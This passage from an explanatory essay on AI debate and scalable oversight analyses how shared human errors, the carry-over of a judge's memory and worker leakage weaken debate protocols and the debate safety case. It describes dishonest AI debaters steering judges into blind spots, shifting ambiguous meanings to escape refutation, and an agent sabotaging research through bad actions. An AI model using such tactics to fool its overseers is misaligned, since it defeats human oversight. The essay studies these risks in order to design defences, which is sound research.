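| People, in Kohli's data | 10 | about 0.08–0.16 | 4.0–5.8 |
| Small open models, in Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Models from seven families, in Kohli | 9 | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Models with varied instructions, in *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Three leading models, in Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
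| One Qwen model asked repeatedly, in Yang and colleagues | 5 | 0.94–0.97 | about 1.0 |

The tasks differ, so small differences between rows mean little. The last row is the closest to HCH, in which every answer comes from a copy of the same person. Asking one Qwen model five times helped hardly more than asking it once. Copies of a human Hugh might vary more, but nobody can measure this.

### Debate before a jury

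In debate, shared error is more dangerous, because the debaters choose which questions the judge has to answer. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, names systematic human error as a weak point in the institute's safety argument for debate. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the institute, explains how debaters could exploit such errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris proposes "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge each debate. This helps if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but if they share a bias, combining their votes can make the error worse.

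In an example with invented figures, each juror is right 90% of the time on most subclaims, but only 30% of the time on the 2% that touch on a popular misconception. The jurors otherwise vote independently.

| | One juror | Majority of 11 jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a random subclaim | 89% | 98% |
| Chance that a liar wins on an ordinary subclaim | 10% | 0.03% |
| Chance that a liar wins on a subclaim in the blind spot | 70% | 92% |

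The jury looks far better than a single juror on a random sample of subclaims. But a dishonest debater who can steer every debate into the blind spot would prefer the jury.

According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that diverse juries may reduce the risk. It leaves open how juries should use their members' confidence, whether jurors should confer and whether to mix people with AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' own experiment, human judges did best when they voted without conferring. *Judge hacking* also stresses the worst case, the most damaging claim a debater could steer towards. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures only the average case, because the debaters had to argue for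 assigned statements.

### Leakage between nodes

Two nodes in a tree often answer the same question in different ways so that each answer can check the other. For instance, one node might estimate the cost of repairing a bridge from a list of materials, and another from the cost of similar repairs. If each method is independently right 80% of the time, and two wrong estimates match a quarter of the time, then matching estimates are right 98% of the time.

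Now suppose that the same worker handles both nodes and, half the time, adjusts the second estimate to match the first. The person at the top of the tree will see the estimates match in 83% of cases instead of 65%, but will have less reason to trust a match, because matching estimates will be right only 87% of the time. If the worker always adjusts the second estimate, a match is no evidence that the estimates are right, and the accuracy is back to 80%.

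Random assignment makes such overlaps common in a small staff. If three people answer each of the two nodes, the chance that at least one person works on both is 71% with a staff of ten and 9% with a staff of 100. A scheduling rule could prevent anyone from working on both nodes if the system could identify which nodes had to be independent, but it would not help with a misconception shared by the whole staff.

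Leakage also makes mistakes harder to correct. In one of Ought's designs, workspaces stay open after the first answer so that later workers can improve them. When someone changes an answer, the system marks as "stale" the workspaces that used it, and other workers revise them. The system can follow the links in the tree, but it has no record of what workers remember from other workspaces. If someone corrects the estimate based on materials, the system will not mark the other estimate as stale, even though it came from the same mistake.

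Some designs divide a text among many workers so that nobody reads a whole harmful argument. This protection weakens if the same person keeps receiving pieces of it. For example, a worker who sees all 20 sentences of an argument in one afternoon may put it back together, even if each sentence appears in a separate node.

Both problems make errors more correlated, so an experimenter cannot tell from the effective sample size which one is responsible. To separate them, the experimenter could assign some workers to both nodes and others to only one. Errors that coincide even among workers who saw only one node must be shared, and any extra correlation among workers who saw both would come from leakage.

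### When repeat workers help

When a tree uses a new person for every node, definitions are inconsistent across nodes. Suppose 20 nodes each rate the safety of one neighbourhood on a ten-point scale. People's standards vary with a standard deviation of about one point, and each rating also has random noise of half a point. The typical error then depends on how the tree uses the ratings.

| What the tree computes | Same worker throughout | A new worker for each node |
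|---|---|---|
| Difference between two neighbourhoods | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Average of all 20 | 1.0 points | 0.25 points |

A strict worker rates both neighbourhoods low, so her strictness cancels out when the tree compares them. If she supplies every rating in an average, her strictness lowers the result, whereas the differing standards of 20 people would largely cancel out. A written definition of "safe" would make workers' standards more alike, but they would still have to interpret it, and if they all misread it in the same way, they would all make the same error.

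Repeat workers can also notice contradictions between answers. The answer at one node may give 1998 as the year a company began trading, while an answer in a distant branch relies on 2003. Each can look reasonable in its own workspace. Ought recognises that failures may go unnoticed because "no one can see the big picture", and suggests a command that turns the whole tree into data for other workers to inspect. But those workers would also see only small parts at a time, and Ought suspects they would find a large tree as hard to reason about as any other complex problem.

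Someone who had worked on both nodes could remember the first date. With three answers per node and a staff of ten, the chance that such a person exists is 71%. This is the same overlap that made leakage likely. It helps if she reports the conflict, because somebody can then look up the date. But if she quietly changes the second answer to match her first, the contradiction disappears from the tree and the error may remain.

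## Can the judge's memory be removed, recorded or tolerated?

Nobody can return a human judge to an earlier state of mind, so designers have to deal with her memory in other ways. They can replace her, record what she has experienced, or use a protocol that still works when some of her verdicts are wrong.

### Replacing or isolating the judge

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
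|---|---|---|---|
| A new person for every question | Everything learned from earlier debates | Whatever people bring from outside | Constant recruiting and training, and no experienced judges |
| Rotation within a pool | Most links between one debate and the next | Habits that the whole pool picks up | More judges to train |
| Breaks | Some fatigue | Beliefs, trust and suspicion | Time |
| Hidden debater identities | Reputations attached to a name | Reputations attached to a role or a style | An honest debater's track record |
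| A saved model of the judge | All carry-over, if the model restarts before every question | The mistakes it had when engineers saved it | Errors in imitating the person |

Hiring a new person for every question comes closest to HCH, but it is expensive because each person must be trained. Suppose a judge needs an hour of training and a debate takes ten minutes. If she judges only one debate, training takes up 86% of her paid time. If she judges 24, it takes up only 20%, but she starts 23 of them with memories of earlier debates.

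Breaks are less effective. An asylum judge's decision still seemed to affect the judge's next one a day later, about half as strongly, so a night's rest probably does not return a judge to s₀.

Hiding the debaters' names works only if their style doesn't identify them. Another AI system could rewrite every argument in a single style, but it might drop the detail that decides the debate, and designers would have to trust that system too.

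A saved model is the only remedy in the table that can restore exactly the same state. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a language model can stand in for a particular person. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. Given a person's interview and survey answers, the model chose the same answer as that person on 72.8% of questions from a large social survey. Two weeks later, the participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers. Fine-tuning a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions raised its accuracy to 75.2%.

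These models predict a person's survey answers almost as well as the person's own earlier answers do. But a debate judge has to decide which argument is right, which is a different task from giving opinions in a survey. The interviews did not improve predictions of how people would play economic games for real money, and the simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earn the most. The simulated answers also varied less than real ones, so a jury of simulated people would probably be less diverse than the people it imitates.

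A reset model is a fixed judge, but it preserves the person's judgment as it was on the day of the interview, including her mistakes. If she believed then that large studies are always reliable, the model may still apply that belief a million debates later, when she has learned better. Meanwhile, debaters can practise against the same weakness, and Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict what they can do. Designers could save a new version of the person every few months, which would bring in what she had learned but also any drift.

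### Cross-examining a saved copy

Saved copies also help check the debaters. *Writeup* describes debates about physics puzzles that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in late 2019. People played the debaters, and the dishonest side often escaped refutation by using ambiguous words.

In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If the opponent denies that the displacement increases, the debater claims to have meant the displacement of the ice alone, which does increase. If the opponent denies that the water spills over, the debater claims to have meant the ice and air together. Neither meaning supports the whole argument, but explaining this takes more text than the judge has time to read.

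Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater as it was when it wrote the claim. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent will attack, so it can't pick whichever meaning of the claim would survive the attack. If it answers consistently, the opponent attacks a step that is false under that meaning. If it doesn't, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. The judge sees only short quotations from the questioning, which happens outside the main debate.

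In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Nobody could read such a solution, but a saved copy can answer a question about any small part of it without knowing what the opponent has asked about the other parts. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because a debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, and also agree with its own earlier copies. Training might therefore be unstable.

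UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that snapshots of a debater's mental state "cannot be fully replicated with humans". Barnes and colleagues suggested two substitutes for experiments with people:

- **Backtracking.** If an answer surprises the questioner, the debaters return to the round in question, fix the answer and replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep asking to go back.
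- **Teams of two.** One member of each team leaves the room before the debate. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed claim and answers the same question. Alice's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins.

They had not tested the second method. One reader pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so a team that expects to lose has a reason to challenge even an honest answer.

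Cross-examination resets the debater and leaves the judge's memory unchanged, but it can partly substitute for that memory. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater might define the same term differently in different subclaims. A judge who sees only one subclaim may miss this, though she might catch it if she remembered the others. Cross-examination, which prover-estimator debate does not include, gives the opponent a way to expose the inconsistency to a judge with no memory.

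If the judge is a model, engineers can measure carry-over directly with saved copies. They can ask a copy that has read the day's debates and a copy saved that morning the same question many times, then compare the two sets of answers. With human judges, the same comparison requires two randomly chosen groups.

### Recording the judge's history

Designers who keep the same human judges can attach a short history of the judge to each question, for example how many debates she has seen that day, what they were about and how she voted. Both honest and dishonest debaters could use this record to predict her verdict. It also leaves out how the debates affected her, and two people who sat through the same debates may have drawn opposite lessons from them.

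Randomising the order of debates stops a debater from placing a helpful case just before its own, so carry-over from the previous case becomes more like noise. Randomising does not help with changes that build up in any order, such as fatigue or growing trust.

Randomizing the order of cases also makes ordinary records usable as an experiment, because the previous case then has nothing to do with the merits of the next one. If judges approve half of all claims, the experiment would need about 3,100 debates to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point effect of the previous verdict, and more than 300,000 to detect a half-point effect, the average in the asylum courts. An effect too small for any affordable study to detect could still matter to a proof that relies on small differences in probability.

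Designers can measure slower changes by asking the judge old questions again. Some disagreement is normal, since participants in a study by Park and colleagues changed about a fifth of their survey answers in two weeks. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose a judge reconsiders 200 old debates and changes 40 verdicts. If this is only noise, about as many should change from yes to no as from no to yes. If 30 of the 40 go from no to yes, noise is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce such an uneven split only about once in 450 tries, and the judge has probably become more lenient.

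Re-asking can miss drift in two ways. The judge may recognise a debate and repeat her earlier verdict. Old debates also come from earlier versions of the debaters, so she may judge those as strictly as before even if she has come to trust the current debaters too much. Designers could add new debates in which they know that one side is lying, which might also keep her alert. UK AISI raises a similar concern that people who audit AI systems may struggle to pay attention when nearly everything they see is fine.

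### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post for UK AISI, accepts that people will make mistakes and looks for a debate that survives them. Irving models the human as

H: X → ΔY,

a map from questions to probability distributions over answers. This is the fixed judge J in different letters, so it allows for noise and systematic error but not memory. Irving then assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a reference distribution μ, although nobody knows which questions those are.

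Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob that it is false. Bob chooses a rule, R, that marks questions making up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate needs the human's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes.

This rule protects against a dishonest Alice who relies on the human's mistakes, because Bob can mark those questions and supply the right answers. But a dishonest Bob can use it to replace right answers with wrong ones. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice therefore wins only if her argument survives changes to any ε-fraction of the answers. If the human is already wrong on a fraction ε, an honest Alice may need an argument that survives errors in a fraction 2ε of the answers.

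R has to cover every possible question, so Bob cannot write it out. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the debate's main question is known. Cliff decides whether to reject each human answer, and is restarted from the same saved state every time so that his decisions cannot depend on earlier ones. He is also tested on random questions from μ to check that he does not reject too many. Alice and Bob then debate, knowing what Cliff will do.

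Cliff has to work out in advance where the human will go wrong, which could be very hard. Irving considered building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree. But different branches can contain overlapping questions, so there is no simple way to divide the allowed rejections among them.

### Which questions count towards ε?

The choice of μ determines what the guarantee means. μ could be the natural distribution, the questions people normally answer. But trained debaters might steer towards questions that are rare in ordinary life, and all of these could fall within the small fraction that people get wrong. μ could instead be the induced distribution, the questions that debates reach. Designers can observe these, but they would have to assume that people are reliable on questions chosen by skilled debaters.

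In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε when many important questions have no known answers to compare with the human's. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide better answers, which would help if designers also know μ. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly, an option Irving admitted "isn't amazing". This bases ε on how cautious the system can be while still making useful progress. If people's true error rate is higher than ε, the guarantee no longer holds.

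In his other objection, Wei Dai replaces the human with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate one program. Only a tiny fraction of all questions about programs are relevant to it, so Bob can overwrite every useful answer. An honest Alice then loses unless she can prove her case without the oracle. Wei Dai asked whether Bob chooses his rule after seeing the main question. In the version with Cliff, Bob does. Irving's reply did not address the example.

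The same difficulty would arise with people. Questions about one bridge make up far less than 1% of the questions people normally answer, so with an ε of 1% Bob could overwrite all of the answers about it. If designers counted only the questions that might come up in a debate about this bridge, Bob could overwrite few of the answers, but people would have to be right about nearly all of those questions. The protocol therefore gives useful guarantees only where there is independent evidence that people are accurate on narrow sets of questions.

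### Can debaters steer the carry-over?

Carry-over can fit within Irving's bound if the judge stays in one state for the whole debate, gets at most a fraction ε of questions wrong in that state, and Bob can predict which ones. If the debate changes her state, a low error rate in each state is not enough.

As an invented example, suppose ε is 2% and Alice's arguments can put the judge into any of ten states, each of which makes the judge wrong about a different 2% of questions. Together these mistakes cover 20% of questions, but Bob can mark only 2%. Alice can choose a state whose mistakes he has not marked, then steer the debate to one of those mistakes. The judge would still score 98% on an accuracy test in any of the ten states. RogerDearnaley, commenting on Irving's post, made the related point that some human errors are mostly random, but manipulation produces errors that are directed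 and predictable.

One response is to check randomly chosen answers. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design proofs that use one AI system and no opponent. In one version, the system commits to a list of all the human answers its reasoning relies on and proves that they lead to its conclusion. The verifier then compares a random sample of these answers with real human judgment. The reasoning must be ε-robust, meaning the conclusion stays the same if any ε-fraction of the answers change. If ε is 1% and more than 1% of the answers are wrong, about 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding an error.

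The system cannot steer the verifier towards a favourable item on the list, and the error fraction applies to the list itself, so designers don't have to choose an outside μ. But the system still chooses the questions in its reasoning, and the proof assumes a fixed oracle. The verifier rejects after a single mismatch, so if carry-over changed 1.6% of the human's answers, an honest system facing 300 checks would be rejected about 99% of the time. The paper suggests making the reasoning more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. Using majority votes for the checks as well would remove many random mismatches, but not those caused by a change that all the people share.

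The stability condition in recent debate protocols is another way to tolerate the judge's memory. Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, the chance of error can grow by at most a factor of ρ per level, or ρᵈ over *d* levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a carry-over effect of half a percentage point on every final judgment could change the overall conclusion up to 32% of the time. To keep that below 5%, the effect would have to be less than about 0.08 percentage points.

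These are worst cases, and independent errors would often cancel out. But the condition limits the chance of error on each subclaim separately, so a low average across subclaims is not enough. If a debater can direct all the carry-over at one subclaim, an error there may be almost certain, and stability then guarantees nothing. Stability also protects only the conclusion of the full argument, and a much smaller shift can remove the honest debater's guaranteed reward.

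### What the debate safety case requires

Buhl and colleagues set out what developers would have to show before relying on debate. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, concerns an AI agent that does AI research in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question, it works for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper, and they then reset the datacentre. The argument rests on four claims:

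1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to optimally.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction below ε during deployment.
4. An agent with so few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim depends on human input. A simulated judge, S, decides the debates by imitating human judgment, H. Developers need to show that systematic error is limited both in H compared with the truth and in S compared with H. Random errors matter less because they should average out during training. Buhl and colleagues propose testing H with trial debates, some on questions with known answers. They acknowledge that good results in mathematics may not carry over to questions nobody can check, that people may have undiscovered biases, and that it is hard to know how much systematic error is acceptable.

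A judge with state can meet this requirement only if her error stays within the limit in every state that the debates might produce. A two-week trial with new judges is weak evidence of how accurate the same people will be after a year. Freezing S after the trial would avoid this problem, but S would then have to judge kinds of questions nobody had tested it on. A reply on UK AISI's forum version of the safety case suggests that simulated judges could also continue training during deployment. If that training used new human judgments, S would pick up any changes in the people who supplied them.

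Continued training is meant to correct changes in the agent. Every answer and action goes through a debate, and developers regularly retrain the agent on the results. This corrects the agent if it drifts from what the judge rewards, but if what the judge rewards changes, the same training makes the agent change with her.

Even a small increase in errors could invalidate the fourth claim. Suppose that sabotaging a paper takes 20 bad actions in a run of 1,000. If each action independently has a 0.5% chance of being bad, fewer than one run in a million will contain 20 bad actions. If the judge's drift lets the rate rise to 2%, about half of all runs will. (Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, because they can't tell in advance which errors will get past the judge.)

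In the same forum discussion, Wei Dai worried about a more lasting change. People tend to accept mistaken philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them, so their final views depend on which arguments they hear first. Irving answered that the system need not resolve every question. People used Newtonian physics successfully before anyone knew what would replace it, and they had some idea of where it had been tested. Debaters could similarly argue that a question lies outside the range where human judgment is reliable, and the system would decline to answer. This makes the system less capable, and it works only if the judge can still recognise those limits after her views have changed. The safety case reduces the risk by excluding questions that involve value judgments.

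The safety case also assumes that the agent cannot coordinate its actions across runs, which is one reason for resetting the datacentre. A judge who remembers earlier debates would connect the runs, because an argument in one could affect her verdict in another. Developers could remove this connection by resetting a simulated judge along with the datacentre, but the people who read the papers and train the next version of the judge would still remember the earlier runs.
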